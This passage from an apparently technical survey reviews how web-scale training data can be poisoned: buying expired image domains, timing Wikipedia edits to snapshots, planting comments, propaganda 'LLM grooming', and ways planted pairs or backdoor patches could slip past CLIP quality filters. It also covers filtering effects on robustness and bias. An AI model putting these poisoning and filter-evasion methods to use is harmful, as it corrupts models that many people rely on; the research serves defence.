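| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
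| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| English part of LAION-5B (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, which does let an attacker control a larger share of the examples. But if the number of planted examples matters more than their share, as the experiments on CLIP and language models suggest, the large recent datasets are more exposed. At July 2023 prices, control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, cost $60 a year.

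A dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning as soon as it is released. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, which gave the earliest domains time to expire.

Split-view poisoning only affects people who download the images after the change. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six domains from each of the ten datasets and logged requests for a year from August 2022. They counted a download only if a single IP address had requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, and they found more than 800 such downloads. Their server answered every image request with an error message, so nobody received a poisoned image.

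The attacker on this route can't write captions, because the published list fixes them. Carlini and colleagues used their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether this limits the attack. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they took 1,000 images whose captions already mentioned the class and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained on the altered data assigned six of the ten pictures to the intended wrong class. In a second test, they paired harmless pictures with captions marked as unsafe, and a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion then rejected nine out of ten.

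Each set of 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The result extends the findings of Carlini and Terzis to a much larger dataset. However, it comes from a single trained model, and the researchers didn't try smaller sets, so it doesn't show how few images would be enough.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used this route by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, which belonged to a domain trader and returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. By August 2022, 183 million of its images differed at least slightly from the originals, but the changes had innocent explanations in the few thousand domains that the researchers inspected. They could have missed a small attack on one of the other four million affected domains.

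These figures describe 2022 and 2023, and the shares will have changed as more domains expired or were bought. By 2024, LAION-400M, LAION-5B and both Conceptual Captions datasets offered digital fingerprints for checking that an image has not changed, but users who skip the check remain exposed. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where this standard safeguard is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it usually is missing, and that three more large datasets had appeared without it since they first published their findings.

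### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia asks builders of text corpora not to crawl its live pages and offers them regular snapshots instead, two a month for the English edition. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before the revert, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can exploit this by timing an edit to fall just before the copy, which is called frontrunning poisoning.

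The program that takes Wikipedia snapshots copies articles in a regular order over almost a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. An attack succeeds if the malicious edit comes before the copy and the reversion comes after it. In the 18 months of edits they examined, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Using cautious values for everything they couldn't observe exactly, they estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

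The researchers made no edits themselves, so they did not test the estimate against Wikipedia's defences. They expect edit limits and blocks on suspicious users to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. A targeted attack might need only a few articles, though, and the attacker could edit the same article again if the first edit was removed too early.

Wikipedia editions in other languages are often more exposed than the English one. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 of them and found that 22 had a higher estimated exposed share than English, with estimates across the 35 ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. Snapshots of small editions take less time and vary less, so their timing is easier to predict. Corpora in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

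English training sets now depend less on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, a language model from 2018. According to Graf and colleagues, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. If 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents contained false text, they would make up about one in 23,000 documents in the corpus, though 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles.

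### Comments on other people's pages

Most of the text in a corpus such as Dolma 3 comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker can't know which of them a crawler will visit. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment planted on a crawled page ends up in the training set:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted | page has comments) × P(page kept | comment extracted)

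The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous stage.

For the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%. To measure the other two, they replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. The table applies the measured shares to a million crawled pages.

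| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes general rules on length, symbols, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English test | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain keeps about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the measured stages. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough for a backdoor. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus.

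Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. If we count only comments that get posted, about 6,300 would be enough for 250 to survive. But an appendix to the paper suggests that only about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account, although the totals in the appendix's table don't match the main sample.

The target of 250 also comes from experiments that planted much longer documents. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, about 3% as many as the average planted document in those experiments. The smallest amount of poison Graf and colleagues tested on their largest model was about 520,000 tokens. Supplying that many would take some 10,000 surviving comments, or almost 8 million attempts at the estimated rate.

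In that test, the planted text was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which would look odd under a blog post. The researchers also tried planted text without the user and assistant labels, at a poison rate of 0.1%. This text shifted the largest model's preferences by 18 points, almost as much as the labelled version, but none of the shift remained after fine-tuning.

Graf and colleagues argue that comments could reach more of a corpus than Wikipedia does, since 0.13% is about twice 0.067%. However, the 0.13% is a share of the pages that enter the filters, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that come out. Because the filters discard most pages, planted comments could make up well over 0.13% of the final corpus, but only if the attacker reached every page with a comment section.

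Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters evaluate whole documents, so a bad comment can enter the corpus along with a good article.

For ethical reasons, the researchers posted nothing on real websites. They confirmed on a private test site that comments appear in the code a crawler reads. Their estimate doesn't account for spam protection, moderators who delete comments, or the chance that the crawler doesn't return after the comment appears. It also covers only one crawl and one openly documented set of filters, and AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

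### Advertisements and machine rewriting

Advertisements also let outsiders pay to put text on other people's pages. In the same study, Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text from advertisers. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because a browser fills them only when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl stores the page's code without running it.

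They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots now contained advertisements, but three quarters of all slots displayed them in separate frames, whose text doesn't become part of the page. About 6% had text in the page itself, which turned out to be automatic topic suggestions from Google and stray program code. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner chooses and publishes like other content.

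Planted text that reaches a corpus may still change before training, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this with the four kinds of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used in 2024. They planted each kind in at least 250 documents that had passed the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

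| Planted content | What the researchers looked for | Documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings and kept about two thirds of the claims. It also kept 70% of the harmful answers, but the model can't learn to respond to a trigger from an answer that no longer appears with it.

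Rewriting removed the gibberish backdoor, which can survive fine-tuning, but mostly preserved planted preferences, which fine-tuning often weakens. Using both rewriting and fine-tuning should therefore make a model harder to poison in either way. However, the test used only one rewriting model and one instruction, and rewriting doesn't protect against poison in the parts of a corpus that builders leave unchanged.

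### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Several groups have set out to poison AI models, or appear to have. Their intent alone doesn't show that their material has entered a training set, and even if it has, it may not have changed a model that people use.

Poison Fountain, which attracted press attention in January 2026, is a web service that generates faulty text and code. Its developers ask website owners to pass this output on to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved and that they drew on the finding that a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model. An anonymous source quoted by another news site, The Register, claims that some of them work for major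 AI companies.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material reaches training data by searching Common Crawl for output from eight web addresses that Reddit users had described as serving generated text. In the six snapshots from January to June 2026, they verified 14 documents from Poison Fountain. They also found 495 from Nepenthes, a trap that leads crawlers through an endless maze of meaningless pages, and 55 from a similar trap built by a blogger.

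The researchers confirmed only one such document in a released training corpus, a Nepenthes page from early 2025 that ended up in FineWeb. Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time and bandwidth, so the page's inclusion in FineWeb was largely a side effect.

These counts are minimums because AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, and the search would miss any website that passes on Poison Fountain's output without saying so. But the one independent site that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could identify as doing this had no record in Common Crawl.

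The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. A set of 250 Poison Fountain documents would not be equivalent, because their faults vary from one document to the next. Researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of those, 68% had at least one fault, such as a baseball report about a team that doesn't exist, or code that does the opposite of what it should. Such varied faults are more like the random errors that largely cancel out. They could still do harm in large quantities, but no effect on a deployed model is known.

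The campaign also seems to depend on very few people. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 that discussed concrete action against AI systems. Only 4.6% of these involved data poisoning in the narrow sense, which excludes altered images. In the forum devoted to Poison Fountain, its developer wrote more than half of the posts.

### Artists who alter their images

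Nightshade, a free tool released in January 2024, is much better known than Poison Fountain, with 465 mentions to 64 in the same set of Reddit posts. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns a false association. Artists use it on work they publish themselves, so they don't need access to anyone else's page. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as both an act of protest and a genuine security concern. Many artists also use it to discourage companies from using their pictures without permission.

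People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues. The download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures went online or entered a training set. In the laboratory, the tool's developers needed fewer than 100 altered images to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, produced for a chosen prompt.

Later studies found that protective changes of this kind work less well when model builders adapt their training or process the images beforehand. An artist can't change a picture that someone has already copied, so a builder can keep the copy until a countermeasure exists. The laboratory result therefore shows what altered images can do to a model whose builders take no precautions. Evidence that altered images affect commercial image generators is lacking.

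### Propaganda networks

The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, published about 3.6 million items on 150 sites in 2024, according to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*. The sites were so awkward for human readers that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected in 2025 that they were mainly meant to be collected by software, as it explains in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* The group called this strategy "LLM grooming".

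Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR came to a similar conclusion after analysing the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years. But a website's design is uncertain evidence of intent, since a badly made site could also result from cheap automation.

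Leaked plans provide more direct evidence. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises a Bloomberg report on documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans included reference websites designed for scraping into AI datasets. One project aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The account, if accurate, establishes intent but doesn't show that any of these pages reached a training set.

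Lautman also describes a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all drew maps that showed occupied Crimea as Russian. The engineer who ran the test blamed this partly on Natural Earth, a free map database that does the same. A single widely copied source could well influence several models. But Natural Earth draws borders according to who controls an area in practice, so its treatment of Crimea isn't necessarily the work of propagandists.

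Evidence that propaganda affects chatbots comes mainly from their answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of cases, and seven of them cited the network's articles as sources, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. The citations suggest retrieval, in which an assistant searches the web while preparing an answer and summarises the pages it finds. A false article can influence an answer this way without having been in any training set. In another test, NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, and they named the network as a source only twice.

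Later studies also point to retrieval. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during that year's parliamentary election in Latvia. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants find sources. A search in Russian may turn up more Russian state media.

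For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics it chose because reliable mainstream coverage was scarce. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions because of how GDI chose the topics. GDI attributes the result to the assistants' searches, which find little except the sites that spread the claims.

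The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots give people in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate combines survey data on chatbot use, the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic, the typical length of a conversation and the share of influenced answers. An error in any of these affects the total, and the estimate doesn't separate retrieval from training. Researchers could separate them by asking the same questions with web search switched off. False claims that persisted may have come from training, possibly on other websites, or the model may have made them up.

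## What quality filters keep and remove

Most of what outsiders put on the web has to pass several filters before a model trains on it. These filters also determine how varied the remaining data is, and therefore which distribution shifts the model can handle.

### From fixed rules to trained filters

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing filters on equal terms. Participants choose which image-text pairs to keep from a pool, then train CLIP with fixed settings. The pool, CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They removed unsafe material (about 19% of the pairs they had downloaded) and near-copies of test images from it, but applied no quality filter.

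The simplest filters are fixed rules. DataComp's basic filter requires an English caption longer than two words and five characters. The image's shorter side must exceed 200 pixels, and its longer side must be less than three times the shorter. These rules remove file-name captions and tiny icons but don't test whether a caption describes its image.

The language rule is imprecise because captions contain little text for a language detector to use. In a random subset of 12.8 million pairs, the detector fastText classified 6.3 million captions as English, while cld3 classified only 2.6 million.

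LAION's builders used a similarity filter that drops pairs whose CLIP score, which measures how well the caption matches the image, is below a cut-off. DataComp's version keeps the top 30% of the pool. According to *Who's in and who's out?*, this corresponds to a cut-off of 0.281 with a smaller OpenAI model and 0.243 with a larger one, so a cut-off applies only to the model that computed the scores.

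The table applies a cut-off of 0.28 to four pairs with invented scores.

| Image | Caption | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | "A brown dog running on a beach" | 0.34 | Kept |
| Dog on a beach | "DSC_0412.jpg" | 0.17 | Dropped |
| Green pheasant | Its Japanese name, *kiji* | 0.24 | Dropped |
| Cat | "A basketball on a court" | 0.12 | Dropped |

The filter removes a useless caption and a false one, but also a correct one. CLIP was trained mostly on English text, so a Japanese name may get a low score even when it fits the picture. A cut-off of 0.23 would keep the pheasant in this example, but in a real crawl it would also keep many bad captions.

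Filtering too strictly can lower accuracy. On the 12.8-million-pair subset, a model trained on the top 30% of pairs reached 5.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 2.5% without a filter. Accuracy fell to 2.1% with the top 10% and to 0.2% with the top 1%. The amount of training was the same each time, so the model trained on the top 1% went through the same 128,000 pairs about a hundred times.

Some pairs also get high similarity scores for the wrong reason. *Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) describes an earlier filter called T-MARS, whose developers noticed that models learn little from images containing the words of their own caption, even though these images score highly. T-MARS masks these words before computing the score. *Devil in the Number* (2023) describes another masking method, intended to recover pairs whose scores are lowered by redundant information. On DataComp's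 smallest pool, it raised average accuracy on shifted test sets from 5.5% to 5.7%. The paper reports this relative improvement as a margin of 3.6%.

Other filters select data for a particular target. One DataComp filter keeps captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class. Another sorts images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP vectors and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. DataComp's best filter combines this image selection with the similarity score.

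In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) instead trained a CLIP model specifically to filter data. They started with OpenAI's weights and continued training on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. They then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and two smaller captioned datasets, and used its similarity scores to keep the top 15% of CommonPool. This reintroduces human review, but only for the filter's training data. Because the verified pairs are not public, they also trained a filter on about 30 million pairs from public datasets. It matched or slightly beat one of OpenAI's CLIP models as a filter.

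Fang and colleagues found that a model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's could filter data just as well. They also tried filtering with a classifier trained to tell ImageNet pictures from random web pictures. Models trained on the pairs it selected from a pool of 128 million reached at most 26.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.9% for a CLIP filter trained on Conceptual 12M and 17.6% without filtering. The classifier uses only the image, so it can't detect a false caption.

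Shechter and Carmon went further by training a scoring model to give more weight to web pairs that help with a target task, such as classifying ImageNet's training pictures. The scoring model assigns weights to a batch of pairs, and a second model takes one training step on the weighted batch. The second model's errors on the target task then determine how to adjust the scoring model. A later version uses the same procedure to combine twelve existing quality scores into one.

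### Higher accuracy under shift without more effective robustness

Filtering clearly improves accuracy on shifted test sets. To find out whether it also improves effective robustness, we need to know how accurate an unfiltered model would be on the shifted sets if it had the same ImageNet accuracy. A rough estimate comes from two models that Gadre and colleagues trained without filtering, one on 1.28 billion pairs and the other on 12.8 billion. With L(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the line through their results is

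L(shifted accuracy) = 0.85 · L(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.36

The table's last column uses this formula. Shifted accuracy is the average accuracy over six companion sets of ImageNet, including sketches, renditions and ObjectNet.

| Pool | Filter | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Expected on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | None | 45.9% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 1.28 billion | Basic rules | 51.6% | 42.3% | 42.4% |
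| 1.28 billion | CLIP score, top 30% | 57.8% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| 1.28 billion | CLIP score and ImageNet-like images | 63.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| 1.28 billion | Data Filtering Network | 67.8% | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| 12.8 billion | None | 72.3% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| 12.8 billion | CLIP score, top 30% | 76.4% | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| 12.8 billion | CLIP score and ImageNet-like images | 79.2% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| 12.8 billion | Data Filtering Network | 81.4% | 68.8% | 71.0% |

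Every filter improved accuracy on the shifted sets, by up to 16 points in the smaller pool and almost 8 in the larger. With the basic rules and the plain CLIP score, shifted accuracy rose about as much as expected from the models' general improvement at the task, so the models stayed almost exactly on the unfiltered line. The filters that favour ImageNet-like data put the models slightly below the line.

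Only two unfiltered models determine this line, and they differ in network size, so gaps of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. Gadre and colleagues' own plot still supports the main result, because models trained with many different filters formed a single trend, well above that of ordinary ImageNet models. The advantage of web data therefore did not come from filtering, and most of it remained after filtering.

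Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet probably explains part of the Data Filtering Network's shortfall. In the 1.28-billion-pair pool, the filter without fine-tuning produced a model with 62.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.8% on the shifted sets, about one point below the line. Fine-tuning the filter raised accuracy to 67.8% and 54.0%, but left the model almost three points below the line.

When Fang and colleagues added ImageNet to the training data, accuracy rose on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but not on sketches, renditions or ObjectNet. When they used ImageNet to fine-tune the filter instead, accuracy rose on all of them. They conclude that their datasets maintain CLIP's robustness. This is true compared with models trained on ImageNet, but their results are less favourable compared with other web-trained models. Their largest model, at the standard image size, scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.3%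 on the shifted sets, while a larger network trained on DataComp's best filtered set scored 83.1% and 74.0%.

Later filters show a similar pattern. In Shechter and Carmon's experiments on the 128-million-pair pool, the combined score gave 35.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 29.4% on the shifted sets. Letting the best-scoring pairs appear more often raised ImageNet accuracy to 40.1%, but accuracy on the shifted sets to only 31.1%. Judging this change by ImageNet alone would overestimate its benefit for unfamiliar images.

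A filter that improves a model on one task can make it worse at others. In the 1.28-billion-pair pool, keeping only pairs whose captions contained ImageNet class names raised ImageNet accuracy by ten points but lowered the average score on retrieval tasks, such as finding the right picture for a sentence, from 41.9% to 35.2%. Filtering by class name probably favours captions that name a single object over those that describe a whole scene.

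These results don't show how much naturally mismatched images and captions in scraped data affect robustness. If natural mismatches have the same effect as random caption swaps, removing them should have increased effective robustness. The similarity filter may have removed useful unusual images along with the mismatches, so that the two effects cancelled out. Or natural mismatches may mainly reduce general accuracy. Separating these explanations would require correcting the captions while keeping every image.

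### When a robust filter passes on its robustness

In theory, filtering can increase effective robustness if the filter model is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data. Nguyen and colleagues proved this in 2022 for their simplified model of signal directions, which they also used to explain why mixing data sources dilutes robustness.

Suppose the unfiltered data have direction *θ*_data and the filter model has direction *θ*_filter. Multiplying each example's features *x* by its label *y*, which is 1 or −1, makes the signal point the same way in both classes. The probability that the filter keeps an example never falls as the inner product of *yx* and *θ*_filter rises. This inner product measures how well the example agrees with the filter model, much as a similarity score measures how well a caption matches an image.

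Theorem 3 assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction and models that do better on the reference set than on the shifted one. If the filter model's slope is higher than that of the unfiltered data, and at most 1, then

slope(unfiltered) < slope(filtered) ≤ slope(filter model)

The reason is that choosing examples by their position along one direction shifts their average only along that direction. The average signal after filtering is therefore

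*θ*_filtered = *θ*_data + *c* · *θ*_filter

with a positive number *c* that depends on how strongly the filter selects. It is as if the builder had mixed in some of the data that made the filter model robust, and the slope of a mixture lies between those of its parts.

Using the directions from the earlier invented example, unfiltered data is at 0° (slope 0.5) and a filter model is at 30° (slope 1). If both vectors have length 1 and *c* is 0.5, the filtered data's direction is about 10°, and the slope rises from 0.5 to about 0.65 (cos 50° / cos 10°).

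The theorem requires the filter model to be more robust but does not require it to be more accurate. This may be one reason why ImageNet accuracy predicts a model's value as a filter so poorly, although Fang and colleagues judged filters by the resulting models' accuracy, not their effective robustness. Under the theorem's assumptions, no amount of filtering can produce a higher slope than the filter's own.

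Nguyen and colleagues offered the theorem as a possible explanation for LAION's success, but left open whether OpenAI's CLIP was more robust than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data. DataComp's figures allow a rough check. The OpenAI model used for the similarity filter scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the shifted sets. An unfiltered CommonPool model with the same ImageNet accuracy should score about 64.5% on the shifted sets, so the filter model was barely more robust than a model trained on unfiltered data. Under the theorem, filtering with it could then improve robustness only slightly, which fits the results for the plain CLIP score.

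### People, places and languages that filters remove

Test sets built around ImageNet's classes reveal little about what a filter does to the rest of the data. *Who's in and who's out?* examined the pairs directly, applying DataComp's similarity filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and comparing the share of each group that the filter kept, or its pass rate. The overall pass rate was 30%.

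English captions passed 48% of the time, the highest rate of any common language. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, English made up 35.5% of captions before filtering. At these rates, it makes up about 57% of captions after filtering, and captions in other languages pass only about 20% of the time. Spanish, Dutch and French did better than most non-English languages, while languages that were already rare tended to lose a larger share of their captions. Pass rates were also lower for pages from non-Western country domains and much higher for stock-photo sites and British and American news sites.

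Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. The researchers also used face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of the person in each of about 11,000 single-face pictures. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The filter removed older women and younger men at particularly high rates.

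The researchers call this pattern exclusion amplification, because groups that were already rare became rarer. The pattern didn't hold for every group when they sorted the faces by similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. Pictures in the Black group had the highest pass rate and pictures in the Asian group the lowest, although the White group was by far the largest. The software's guesses are also unreliable, and a group's low pass rate may reflect worse alt-text on the websites some pictures came from, rather than CLIP treating the group differently.

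In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that will only be used in English can do without foreign-language captions. They translated all the captions in DataComp's 128-million-pair pool into English and filtered the pool again with a public Data Filtering Network. The table compares four training sets, each with the cut-off that gave the best average results. GeoDE contains images of everyday objects from six world regions, and its column gives accuracy for the region where accuracy was lowest.

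| Captions | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted sets | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 23.6% | 66.6% |
| Originals in all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 26.0% | 68.8% |
| All captions in English translation | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 27.5% | 70.9% |
| Originals and translations together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 28.0% | 72.5% |

Restricting the data to English originals gave the worst result in every column, even though ImageNet's pictures come mostly from North America and Western Europe. Translation helped because it changed which images passed the filter. Images with foreign captions no longer scored lower because of text the filter could not process. Having all the text in one language doesn't explain the benefit, since ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4% when the researchers kept the images chosen using the original captions and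 only replaced the text with translations.

Accuracy under distribution shift rose along with ImageNet accuracy in these experiments, so they are stronger evidence of better models than of greater effective robustness. Still, they show that a filter can discard useful diversity without making the data cleaner, as when it removes a Turkish caption that correctly describes a Turkish house.

A much larger experiment suggests that standard tests can fail to show this drawback. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs at Google and removed only harmful images and personal information. They compared training once on the full set with training ten times on a random tenth of it, so both models saw the same number of examples. Their largest model had a zero-shot error on ImageNet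 of 24.9% with the full set and 25.6% with the tenth. The differences across the standard tests were not statistically significant.

The gains were larger on tasks that require knowledge of many parts of the world. Dollar Street contains pictures of household items from homes in many countries and at many income levels. With ten labelled examples per place, the model's error in predicting where a picture came from fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. Its error in naming the item fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. The model therefore learned more from the extra data about what homes look like in different places than about recognising the objects in them.

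Wang and colleagues also report that filtering by CLIP score removes a disproportionate amount of cultural content, and that this bias remains significant even at 100 billion examples. However, their CLIP-filtered set of 5 billion pairs contains only English alt-text, so some of the loss may come from the language restriction.

Text filters can be biased in similar ways. *Who's in and who's out?* cites work by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that the quality filter for GPT-3's training data favoured writing from larger schools in wealthier, urban areas. Dodge and colleagues found that the word list used to clean C4 was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalised groups. These findings don't show how well the resulting models handle unfamiliar text. The image experiments suggest testing text filters on tasks unlike their target, since selecting textbook-like pages could improve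 a model's performance on exam questions but worsen it on other tasks.

### How planted pairs fare

A similarity filter should remove the crudest planted pairs, such as the cat with the basketball caption in the worked example. Carlini and Terzis added their pairs directly to the training set, without passing them through a similarity filter. Some of their attacks would presumably take more attempts if the dataset were filtered this way. But none of the filtering experiments by Gadre, Fang, Shechter and their colleagues included planted pairs, so they don't show how many would pass a filter.

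An attacker who knows about the filter can also download OpenAI's public CLIP models, score candidate pairs in advance and publish only those that pass. Choosing a wrong class that resembles the right one, such as captioning a wolf as a husky, might lower the score only slightly. Writing the word "basketball" across the cat picture might raise the score of the false caption, for the same reason that led to T-MARS. But the added word could weaken an attack on the original photograph, because the model might learn to respond to the word instead of the cat.

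A backdoor attack can use accurate captions. The attacker could put a small patch on real basketball pictures and caption them correctly, and a similarity filter would keep these pairs unless the patch lowered their scores too far. In the earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers, correctly labelled poison had to make up a much larger share of the data than mislabelled poison, so a filter that removes false captions could still force the attacker to poison more data. But unlike a purpose-built poison detector, a quality filter doesn't check for a repeated patch or an unusual group of similar captions.

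Filtering can also increase the influence of planted pairs that pass. In DataComp, the total number of training examples stays the same, so the model sees each remaining pair more often when the filter is stricter. Suppose the unfiltered pool contains *k* planted pairs, and training passes over it once. If a filter keeps a share *f* of all pairs and a share *s* of the planted ones, the expected number of encounters with planted pairs is

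*s* · *k* / *f*

Suppose a pool contains 300 planted pairs, and each appears once in training without filtering. If a filter keeps 20% of the pool but half of the planted pairs, and training length stays the same, the remaining 150 appear five times each, or 750 times in total. A filter reduces this total only if it rejects planted pairs at a higher rate than ordinary ones. In one of Shechter and Carmon's datasets, which repeated high-scoring pairs on purpose, some pairs appeared up to 56 times.

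Seeing the same pair repeatedly may be less effective than seeing many different ones, so the number of encounters doesn't directly predict the success rate. The number still matters for the comparison with text, where planted comments passed the quality filters nearly as often as ordinary comments. If planted pairs also pass an image filter nearly as often as ordinary pairs, stricter filtering won't do much to reduce their share of the training data.

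Filtering a dataset before its release does not protect against someone swapping an image afterward. The similarity score was computed from the original image, and a user who downloads the replacement may not compute a new one. Gadre and colleagues published a digital fingerprint of every image in CommonPool so that users can detect such swaps. Scoring the images again after download would catch only crude replacements.

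An attacker could also target the filter model. Fang and colleagues tested how much the quality of its training data matters by starting with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M and gradually replacing them with unfiltered web pairs. The model's own ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but its value as a filter dropped as soon as a small portion of the data was unfiltered. The datasets it then selected were only slightly better than unfiltered data. The added pairs were ordinary web noise, not chosen to produce a particular error, although Fang and colleagues describe the training data as "poisoned".

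A deliberate attacker would instead want a filter that works well in general but gives high scores to a chosen kind of false pair. The dataset's builder might not notice, because the filtered data would still produce an accurate model. Such an attack could affect many datasets at once, since the builders of LAION and DataComp both relied on OpenAI's CLIP models. Fang and colleagues did not test this attack.

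An attacker may also be able to access the trusted set more easily than its name suggests. The public Data Filtering Network learned partly from Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M, which both included images on lapsed domains in 2022. A builder can rule out swapped images by checking their fingerprints before training a filter. Checking these few million pairs takes far less work than checking the billions that the filter will later score, and an error in the smaller set could have much wider effects.

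## Detecting planted examples and training in spite of them

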